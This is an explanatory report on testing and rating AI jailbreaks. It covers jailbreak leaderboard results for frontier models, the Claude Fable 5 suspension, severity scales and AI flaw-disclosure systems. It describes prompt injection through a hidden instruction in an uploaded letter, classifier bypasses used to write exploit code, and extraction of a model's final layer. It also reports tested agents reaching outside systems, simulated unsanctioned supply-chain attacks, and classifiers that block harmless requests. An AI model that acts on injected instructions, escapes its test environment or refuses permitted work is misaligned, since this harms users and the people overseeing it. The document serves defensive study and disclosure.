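In June and July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 fixed attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

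The team paired these attacks with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). To save money, it first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack worked on at least half, the team tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

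| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About 6% of the random attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's, although the expert hadn't tailored them to Grok. A developer that measured only random attacks would badly underestimate what a skilled person could do.

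The cost estimates are less reliable than the counts. The figures for Grok and Gemini divide the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found, which gives $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend if she stopped at her first success, counting near-identical jailbreaks as less than separate finds. This gives $206 for the same jailbreak. Both measures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They are good for ranking models, and the ranking stayed the same under every variation the team tried, but they don't show what a real criminal would pay.

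The automated grader probably made the weaker models look safer than they are, because a human check found that it missed 23.6% of successful attacks. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, an attack had to work on about 98% of the requests to score 75%. But nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct, so some may have been useless. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models much less competent.

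The rule of three also applies to the two models on which testing found no universal jailbreaks. After 1,000 failures, up to 0.3% of the possible combinations could still be universal, which is about 300,000 of the more than 100 million that the 67 techniques allow. There may be none, but 1,000 tests can't rule them out. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, though they note that these can work especially well against the strongest defences.

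### Two results for GPT-5.6

AISI also tested GPT-5.6 and did find universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says AISI found them in the cyber domain in every round of testing before the 9 July launch, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

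Both results can be right. AISI could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy the monitor enforced, and how the classifiers labelled each attempt, so it could adjust its attacks. Timm and colleagues bought ordinary access and sent attacks they had fixed in advance. AISI's jailbreaks had to keep working throughout long tasks with tools, while FAR.AI scored written answers. FAR.AI also tested Sol later, in the week after launch, when OpenAI had already worked on AISI's findings. The two results alone can't show which of these differences mattered most.

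Before relying on a clean result, a developer should therefore ask whether the tester would have found a weakness if one existed. FAR.AI's method found hundreds of jailbreaks in two models, so it clearly detects weak safeguards, but it seems much less able to detect the remaining weaknesses in strong ones. It found nothing in GPT-5.5 either, which AISI had broken, although OpenAI may have repaired the model in between. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies says his team has broken every frontier model it tested, though the work is getting harder.

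AISI had help that criminals don't get, so its result doesn't show that any criminal could break GPT-5.6 in an afternoon. For a hospital choosing a model, FAR.AI's result is a good reason to avoid the models that fall to cheap, public techniques, and AISI's is a good reason not to rely on any model's safeguards alone.

### Testing more than the model

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object that AI red teams usually start once a model exists and examine only its behavior. They argue that red teaming, which began in military war games, was meant to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. They want red teams to examine the whole system as well as the model, at seven stages from the first idea to retirement.

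At the first stage, the hospital's red team would ask whether sorting patients needs AI at all, and what the chatbot must never do. At the design stage, it might ask what happens if nurses stop checking the chatbot's decisions. A patient can jump the queue by falsely typing "chest pain", even if the model is perfectly secure. This works because the hospital acts on whatever patients type, so the remedy might be a quick check by a nurse.

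Majumdar and colleagues support their case mostly with history and argument, so they can't say how many more flaws a wider exercise would find. A team told to question everything might also test nothing thoroughly. But their criticism applies to FAR.AI's comparison, which didn't test models inside working products. It also means the deployer has to do testing that the developer can't, because only the hospital knows which records its chatbot can open and what its staff do with the answers.

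Red teaming is only for show if nobody fixes the problems it finds. A hospital that commissions a test, files the report and launches the system without repairs is arguably more negligent than one that never tested, because it knew about the danger. Testers also need protection, since spending weeks with violent or hateful material can harm them psychologically. Employers should at least rotate the work and let people refuse particular topics.

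### Keeping tests contained

In 2026, AI agents reached systems belonging to outside organisations during several evaluations of their hacking ability. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models got onto the internet from environments that were supposed to be sealed, while AISI's testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

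Those organisations hadn't agreed to take part, so anyone running such a test has a duty to contain it. Telling the model it has no internet access doesn't contain the test. Anthropic's models were told this, but a configuration error gave them access. Testers should block outside connections by default and check the block themselves before the model starts. If a test does need the internet, someone should write down why, watch the test live and be able to stop it. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that AISI's lessons also concerned internet access, live monitoring and test design. The Australian government has published guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*.

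Tests of dangerous abilities often require testers to turn safeguards off. OpenAI stressed that the incidents involved reduced safeguards and didn't reflect ordinary use. That may reassure customers, but turning safeguards off strengthens the duty to contain the test, because they normally protect outsiders. If a developer hires another firm to run the evaluation, the contract should specify who checks the isolation, or each firm may assume the other did. A team whose test escapes should stop the test and tell the organisation it reached, and may have to notify the authorities.

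Simulation is the safest form of containment. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the outside world, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real computer. But a simulation can only show what a model attempts, not whether the attempt would work on a real network.

### What standards and law require

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Under the code, developers test every model and system before release, and deployers test them again before use, with the developers' help. The code recommends that testers be independent and that developers share their findings with deployers. It treats a major update as a new version that needs new tests. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European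 standard, EN 304 223.

The code and the standard are voluntary unless a contract requires them, and neither sets a number of attempts or a pass mark. But a court might treat the standard as evidence of what a careful company does.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It names poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, which would include extracting training data. Jailbreaks and prompt injection can also fall under its general requirement that systems resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, though it doesn't name them. Article 9 requires testing before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance, so choosing the pass mark after testing is a breach of the Act as well as bad practice.

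Most of these duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, the National Law Review reported that month. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the earlier date probably applies to the hospital's chatbot. If the chatbot also counts as a medical device, the later date may apply.

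The developer of the underlying model may already have duties under the Act. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. That testing doesn't cover what the hospital builds on top of the model. The hospital also can't wait until December 2027 to start testing, because EU data protection law already requires organisations that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly where the risk calls for it.

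## Judging how serious a flaw is

Testing usually turns up more flaws than a team can fix at once, so someone has to decide which to fix first. This is an ethical decision because it affects other people. If a hospital rates a leak of patient records through its chatbot as minor, the fix may take months and the patients may never hear about the leak. If it rates a harmless trick as critical, it may switch the chatbot off, leaving patients who depend on it at night without it.

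Deadlines can also depend on the rating. Satter (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, reported that the US cyber defence agency, CISA, had cut federal officials' deadline for dealing with serious vulnerabilities to three days, citing threats from AI. Staff who have three days to deal with one flaw will put others off, so an inflated rating can delay work on a flaw that would hurt more people.

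### How CVSS scores a software bug

Security teams usually rate software bugs from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or a victim's help, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Log4Shell, a bug discovered in 2021 that let strangers run their own code on a huge number of servers, scored 10.

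CVSS suits attacks that resemble break-ins. If a prompt injection makes a hospital's chatbot show one patient another's record, an analyst can score the loss of confidentiality. A jailbreak that gets the model to write malware for use elsewhere is much harder to score. It takes no data from the developer, changes none and leaves the service running, so on a literal reading the base score is 0, however much damage the malware does. Another analyst might count the forbidden answer as a loss of integrity and get a very different score. CVSS also measures difficulty too coarsely to separate an attack that works every time from one that works once in 50 tries.

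Even for ordinary software, the CVSS score is a poor guide on its own. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a bug or whether the affected machine is exposed to the public. It also cites research suggesting that choosing which bugs to fix by severity score alone is no better than choosing at random. CISA now bases its deadlines for federal agencies on a decision framework called SSVC instead of CVSS. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given bug in the next 30 days. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be difficult to build because most evidence of their use is in developers' private logs.

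### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a developer and a government disagreed about the severity of a jailbreak and had no agreed scale for judging it. Anthropic published safety documentation for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. According to Resilient Cyber, researchers at Amazon allegedly found a way past the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited them.

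On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models. Satter describes an order to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, 18 days later, though some accounts put the suspension at 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, verified this result.

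According to Resilient Cyber, the government was concerned that a frontier model that people could jailbreak into producing attack code was a national security risk. Anthropic called the bypass a borderline case involving routine defensive work. It said that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that even limited jailbreaks can be dangerous, but it also calls this one "narrow" and "alleged".

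If Anthropic's tests were sound, they are good evidence that the demonstrated exploits gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, which might also have gotten Fable 5 to do harder work that Haiku couldn't do. Finding out would require testing the technique on tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

The government's reasoning also needs a limit. In the same month, Vassilev, who co-wrote NIST's taxonomy of attacks, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If the mere existence of a jailbreak justified a suspension, no capable model could stay online. Suspending Fable 5 also harmed people who were using it to find and repair bugs in their own software, because they lost access along with everyone else.

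### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), so that developers and governments could describe the risk of a jailbreak in the same terms. It is working on the scale with partners that include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had reported the bypass. A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes:

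| Axis | What the rater judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
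| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill with language models. A jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste is easy to weaponize, but it might help only beginners. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 100 bugs and only five are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find those five.

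The rater adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the score for capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Raters can raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output severe enough to need a response by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other known flaws.

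Because the scores are added, a point for discoverability counts as much as a point for capability gain. A well-known jailbreak that helps attackers slightly could therefore get the same total as a secret one that helps them a great deal. If the finder keeps a technique confidential, its discoverability score also falls, and a developer might take the lower rating as a reason to postpone the fix, which would harm the people the finder was trying to protect. The developer should at least work out what the rating would be if the technique leaked.

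### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with three imaginary cases in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell. Two take place in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool or model could find the bug. The attacker gets a secret way into a huge number of servers, so the capability gain is high. A technique that found only this bug would score zero for breadth, but the rater could raise the final level, because Anthropic counts a new critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to do so.

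In the remaining case, set today, Log4Shell is public and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model has done essentially the same thing in all three cases, but publicly available tools have improved.

This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, but it doesn't measure how much danger people are in. Once Log4Shell became public, criminals used it to attack servers in large numbers. A jailbreak that found the bug a week later would have added little, even though server owners were in most danger then. A hospital with affected servers needed to patch them immediately, however the jailbreak would have been rated.

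Rating a jailbreak only by its example output also penalizes careful finders. A researcher who wants to prove that a jailbreak works without creating a new weapon may sensibly ask the model for an old bug that everyone has patched. Her finding would then be rated informational, while someone more reckless who used the same technique to find an unknown hole in hospital software would get a much higher rating. Raters should therefore score what the technique could get the model to do, which the developer can check by trying the technique on harder tasks in a sealed environment.

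### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It also covers cyber jailbreaks and closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* suggests that Anthropic may have helped develop it, but had no confirmation. The main changes from the draft are these:

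- **Grouping.** Capability gain and capability scope, the new name for breadth, together measure severity. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.
- **Scores.** Each of the four runs from 0 to 3, whereas capability gain went up to 4 in the draft.
- **The role of capability gain.** It acts as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. In the draft it had a special role only when it was zero.
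- **The top score for capability gain.** A 3 means that the jailbroken model performs cyberattacks about as well as it would without safeguards. Anthropic's top score depended on how much the output would help an expert.

The new top score is easier to test because a developer can give the same tasks to the jailbroken model and to a copy without safeguards. But outsiders usually have no such copy, so they have to trust the developer's result. A fully jailbroken model could also get a 3 when it is only slightly better than public tools, unless raters compare it with those tools too.

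Scoring severity and likelihood separately should help a team choosing between a severe but obscure flaw and a minor, well-known one. The final rating adds the two scores, so a developer that reports only that rating hides the difference between such flaws.

A jailbreak can still be harmful when its capability gain is zero. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model that helps flood a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy this as a service, so the jailbreak gains them nothing unless it produces a better attack than they could buy. The Forum leaves such cases to a platform's usual policies and standard security ratings. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on version 1.0 before then.

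### Whether two raters would agree

A scale meant to settle disputes should give similar results when different people use it. Raters will probably agree about discoverability if a technique is already on a public forum. They are likely to disagree more about capability gain, because they have to imagine what an expert attacker could do without the model. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic would presumably have scored capability gain at or near zero, and the government would have scored it much higher.

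Small disagreements between raters can add up. If the total is the sum of scores from 0 to 3 on four axes, a cautious rater who gives one point more than a colleague on every axis ends up four points higher, a third of the 12-point range. Random differences would partly cancel out, but differences caused by a rater's employer or profession probably wouldn't.

The Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks, according to Business Standard. That will show little about whether raters agree unless several people score each jailbreak separately. In a useful trial, raters from developers, governments and universities would score the same 30 reports, and the organizers would publish how often they chose the same level. Some of the reports should concern models made by the raters' own companies, to test whether raters are more lenient with those.

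### Which tools count as the baseline

To rate capability gain, the rater needs to know what to compare the jailbreak with. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), which covered risk thresholds for whole models, treated the choice of baseline as an open question. Anthropic's draft mentions tools that attackers already have, such as scanners and public exploit frameworks. According to Tom's Hardware, the baseline in the Forum's version also includes other language models with weaker safeguards.

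Considering other models when rating a flaw makes sense if the only question is what an attacker gains. Grok 4.5 was easy to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, and according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, anyone could find the building blocks of some of the successful attacks in about 15 minutes of searching. An attacker who can get the same help from Grok gains nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5. But this approach lets the least careful company lower the ratings of everyone else's flaws. If two models have the same weakness, each developer can point to the other and rate its own flaw as informational, and neither has to fix it.

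0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects. A technique that breaks ten models is worse than one that breaks a single model, whereas on the CJS scale the other nine could count as alternatives and reduce the capability gain. 0DIN's approach is better for deciding how many developers need to know about a flaw, while CJS is better for deciding whether one developer's fix would by itself make any difference to attackers.

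A reasonable compromise is to leave a rival's jailbroken model out of the baseline as long as the rival could still fix it. Public scanners and open-weight models would count, since nobody can withdraw them. This would overrate some flaws that give attackers nothing new today, but it would keep both developers responsible for fixing their own models.

Raters should also date their scores and list the tools they used for comparison. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes a similar practice at Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models on real systems such as phones and databases. A secret bug can become public within a week, and a model can then pass the test by remembering the bug instead of discovering it. Irregular therefore ties each evaluation to a timestamped record of the system versions, settings and scoring rules. An undated CJS rating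 could also mislead, because a jailbreak rated critical in March might be informational by September.

### Harms the scale leaves out

CJS and the Forum's version cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The flaws that worry the hospital most are mostly of other kinds:

| Flaw in the hospital's chatbot | Does CVSS fit? | Does CJS fit? | What should decide the urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
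| It shows one patient another's record | Yes, as lost confidentiality | No | How many records it exposes and how sensitive they are |
| A jailbreak makes it recommend a dangerous dose | Only if a wrong answer counts as lost integrity | No | Whether a patient could see the answer and act on it |
| A patient tricks it to jump the queue | Partly, as lost integrity | No | How much longer sicker patients wait |
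| A jailbreak makes it find unknown bugs in other companies' software | Badly | Yes | What attackers could do with the bugs that they couldn't do before |

Other scales cover some of what is missing. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN extended its scoring to illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright violations. Each subject has a module that measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much of the prohibited content a model produces, and these results feed into an overall score from 0 to 10. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, which also covers poisoning. None of these scores gives the hospital a way to compare a leaked record with a dangerous dose.

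The effects of a jailbreak also depend on where the model is deployed. One that makes a customer-service chatbot insult people may be embarrassing, but the same technique could be disastrous if the model controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber expects that deployers will have to adjust for this themselves, and that most won't, because few did so with CVSS. Microsoft's advice, as Business Standard reports it, is to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. That is good advice after an incident, but a team with a new report has to estimate consequences that haven't happened yet.

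CJS also leaves out the harm a fix can do. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers should weigh the risk of answering a security request against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users make it. Anthropic considers similar questions when it decides what its classifiers should block, but not when it rates a jailbreak. Fable 5's classifiers are already designed to block some harmless requests as a precaution. When Resilient Cyber's author asked the model for recent research on jailbreaks, the system switched the conversation to an older model. If a high rating leads a developer to block even more, defenders lose more of the help they need. This harm shouldn't lower the rating, but the developer should consider it when choosing a fix.

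### Developers who grade their own flaws

The most serious objection to these scales is that the companies being graded write them and will often assign the grades. A developer has an interest in a low rating, since a high one could bring bad publicity, urgent work or another suspension. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own scoring systems for vulnerabilities, and would prefer to have a body such as OWASP in charge. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS project, and so also has an interest in who runs the scale. The project's other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

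*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for models and the safeguards each level requires, much as the US Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners inside AI companies would check the safeguards.

Developers can argue that they are often the only people who can grade a jailbreak quickly and well. They can search their logs for earlier uses of it, run it thousands of times and compare the results with those from a model without safeguards. An outside examiner without that access would have to guess, and waiting for access might leave the flaw open for weeks. Governments aren't neutral either, because officials who fear being blamed for an attack may overrate a flaw, and a suspension would harm other people rather than them.

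These are good reasons for a developer to produce the first rating, but not for making that rating final. The floor rule offers less protection than it seems to because it applies only after someone has scored the four axes. If a developer wrongly scores the capability gain as zero, the process ends immediately, so the floor rule never applies.

The developer should publish its scores with the evidence for each one, once that is safe, and let the finder record a different rating. If the two ratings differ by more than one level, an outside evaluator such as CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute could run the technique and decide. Until then, the higher rating should determine how fast the developer works on a fix, since hurrying unnecessarily mostly wastes staff time. The developer should have stronger evidence before switching the service off, because that harms users immediately.

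## Reporting a flaw to those who can fix it

Suppose a doctoral student has a hospital's permission to test its triage chatbot. She uploads a referral letter containing a hidden instruction, and the chatbot replies with details from another patient's medical file. The hospital can't do anything about this prompt injection flaw until she reports it. She has to confirm the flaw, measure how often the attack works and find out whom it affects. She also has to choose recipients, write the report and agree on a publication date. If nobody answers, she has to take the report to someone else.

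If she sees signs that someone is already exploiting the flaw, she should send the hospital a two-line warning at once. Otherwise she can take a day or two to check the flaw before reporting it.

### Confirming the flaw and counting successes

Language models make things up, so the other patient may not exist. The student can check with two test accounts, as in the airline case, by storing an invented detail in one and attacking from the other. If the detail comes back, the leak is real. She should also upload the same letter without the hidden instruction. If the chatbot leaks the detail anyway, she has found a different flaw, which needs a different fix.

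Next the student counts how often the attack works. Suppose it works in 6 of 50 attempts. That suggests a success rate of 12%, but after so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. At 6%, the hospital's analyst would need about 50 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. The student should put that number of attempts in the report.

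Recipients have less patience for weak reports now that AI agents write so many. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the average report to its bug bounty is three times as long as in 2023. One version of Anthropic's programme rules on HackerOne requires a working demonstration and lets the company close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. A finder who drafts her report with a chatbot should also consider where the draft goes. On a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), a contributor worried that embargoed details could leak through public services whose operators train on users' prompts. The leak was hypothetical, but the finder can avoid the risk by using a model that runs on her own computer.

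### Choosing who gets the report

The report goes to the hospital first, because it can cut off the chatbot's access to records that same evening. It goes next to the developer of the underlying model, since the developer's other customers may have the same problem.

Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking the details during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% with four recipients and 33% with 20. So the student should send the hidden instruction itself only to people who can fix something, and give anyone else a general warning.

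Developers often have two or three addresses for reports, according to Longpre and colleagues, and some people give up on finding the right one and post their jailbreaks on social media. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lists one address for jailbreaks and other safety issues and a separate form for security vulnerabilities. Someone who can't tell which kind of flaw she has found should use the security channel and ask the staff there to forward the report.

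### What a usable report contains

The student's report might look like this:

| Item | What she writes |
|---|---|
| System and model | The hospital's triage chatbot; underlying model and version if she can see them, otherwise "unknown" |
| Access route | The patient website, with an ordinary account, from Britain |
| Time and session | 3 November, 14:10 to 16:30, with the session identifiers |
| Steps | The exact letter, the settings and the order in which she did things |
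| Success rate | 6 of 50 attempts, and none of 50 without the hidden instruction; allow about 50 attempts to reproduce it |
| Expected and actual behaviour | It should show only the user's own record; it showed another account's |
| Harm | Anyone who can upload a letter could read parts of another patient's file; no sign that anyone has |
| Evidence | Screenshots showing the invented detail |
| Disclosure | Hospital and developer told on 5 November; nobody else knows; she plans to publish on 3 February |

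Besides the model's name, a report needs to say whether the finder used it through a website, a programming interface (API) or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need this detail because people use the same model in all these ways. The country also matters because local law may impose duties on the company. Recipients called the finder's publication plans critical for setting priorities, although only CERT/CC and Google asked about them in their forms.

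She doesn't need to explain what caused the leak. An outsider usually can't tell whether it came from the training data or the hospital's own instructions, and a confident guess could mislead the analysts.

### What to leave out

The student's report, like the log of her tests, should leave out passwords and the contents of any real patient's record. The hospital can use the session identifier to find the exchange in its own logs. If a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, the developer needs the prompt, preferably sent over an encrypted channel, but the finder can describe the answer in general terms.

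Sexual images of children need different handling, because possessing or sending even synthetic ones may be a crime whatever the purpose. Of the 12 reporting systems in the survey by Longpre and colleagues, one had guidance on this. The child-safety organisations they consulted recommended two separate reports. In the first, the finder submits detailed evidence only to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and follows its instructions. The second names the model and the type of risk, with no images or prompts. Someone who already has such an image should ask that body or a lawyer what to do before doing anything else with it.

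### Proposals for disclosing AI flaws

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a counterpart to coordinated vulnerability disclosure that covers flaws in machine learning models more broadly. They argue that the existing system has few precedents for such cases. For example, when researchers fooled Cylance's AI-based antivirus product, CERT/CC published a note, but the flaw never got a CVE number, the standard identifier for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.

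Under their proposal, a developer publishes an extended description of what its model is for, so that someone reporting a flaw can show where the model falls short. If the two disagree about whether something is a flaw, an independent panel decides. Organisers tried this at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2024. Participants received a description of a model, submitted reports with statistical evidence and could take disputes to a panel. Longpre and colleagues regard the trial as proof that the approach is feasible at scale. The trial is weaker evidence that a company would accept an outside panel's ruling on its main product.

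CERT/CC has handled AI cases within its existing process, and Householder and colleagues there published lessons from those cases in 2024. Longpre and colleagues cite that work as a sign that coordinators have begun to take on AI vulnerabilities, although few AI researchers know that coordinators exist. Householder had earlier designed Vultron, a formal protocol for cases that involve many vendors at once, such as a jailbreak that works on five companies' models. However, CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities, and a jailbreak may not count as one.

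*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by many of the researchers who later built FLARE-AI, set out a broader plan: standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for finders, disclosure programmes with a wide scope and legal protection, and shared infrastructure for getting reports to everyone affected. Majumdar and colleagues describe a way to distribute reports in which organisations would subscribe to tags at a coordination centre. Meta would then receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3", and a government agency would receive every report labelled as a cybersecurity risk.

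The proposed panel helps when a developer has read the report and denies the problem, while shared distribution helps when the developer would otherwise never have received it.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the standard report and the distribution system. Longpre and colleagues started by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Three allow anonymous reports, nine have a route to making a flaw public, and eight have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. Even so, the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could have the same weakness. The forms also vary a great deal in length:

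| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for security bugs | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, for AI bounties | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. They wanted a short form, while recipients wanted more detail, so the team compromised on six required fields, with others that appear only when earlier answers make them relevant. It also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original sounded like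 a confession by the person reporting. Most of the organisations were North American or European, so the form may be less suitable for people reporting flaws from other regions.

A report in FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the software stops the submission and shows guidance on the proper authorities. The answers to the other two questions determine which questions follow. After the finder names the affected models, the software suggests recipients, such as the developers, CERT/CC for a vulnerability, or an incident database for harm that has occurred. It sends the report by email or API to each recipient she picks, converting it to the recipient's own format where necessary. She can also download the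 report and send it herself. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

The student could use it to reach the model's developer and CERT/CC at the same time. She should leave the public incident databases unticked until her embargo ends. She would probably still have to contact the hospital herself, because the list includes only AI developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators, and most deployers are none of these.

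Longpre and colleagues developed FLARE-AI with CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and several of these collaborators have committed to connecting their systems to it. The version they describe is an early demonstration. So far, they have better evidence of the problem than of FLARE-AI's effectiveness, and they leave it to future research to find out whether it leads to more reports or faster triage.

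### How three reports went

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues described an extraction attack on commercial models. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every item in its vocabulary. Because the list is much shorter than the vocabulary, the scores contain a pattern that an attacker can use to work out the list's length and, with more queries, most of what there is to know about the layer. The researchers extracted the whole layer from two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the length, for under $200, and estimated that the rest would cost less than $2,000.

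The case went through these stages:

1. **Discovery.** The team worked out the attack and checked it on downloadable models such as LLaMA, where it knew the right answers.
2. **Permission.** OpenAI approved the extraction before the team took the last layers of its models.
3. **Confirmation.** OpenAI helped to check that the attack had worked, and the team then deleted the data.
4. **Notice.** The team told every service it knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular ones that weren't, because a variant might work on them.
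5. **Fixes.** OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.
6. **Publication.** The paper came out in March 2024, with the defences already in place.

This case was easier than most. The companies could respond by changing what their APIs allowed, without training a new model. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind and one member worked at OpenAI, so they had little need for a reporting form. Another team found the same flaw independently, which suggests that a much longer embargo wouldn't have kept it secret.

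Longpre and colleagues use this attack as their sample FLARE-AI report, which shows that a neatly completed form can still mislead. The report classifies the flaw as a real-world incident that has caused harm, although researchers carried out the attack with OpenAI's approval. It also names only OpenAI's model, so the automatic routing might never have sent the report to Google.

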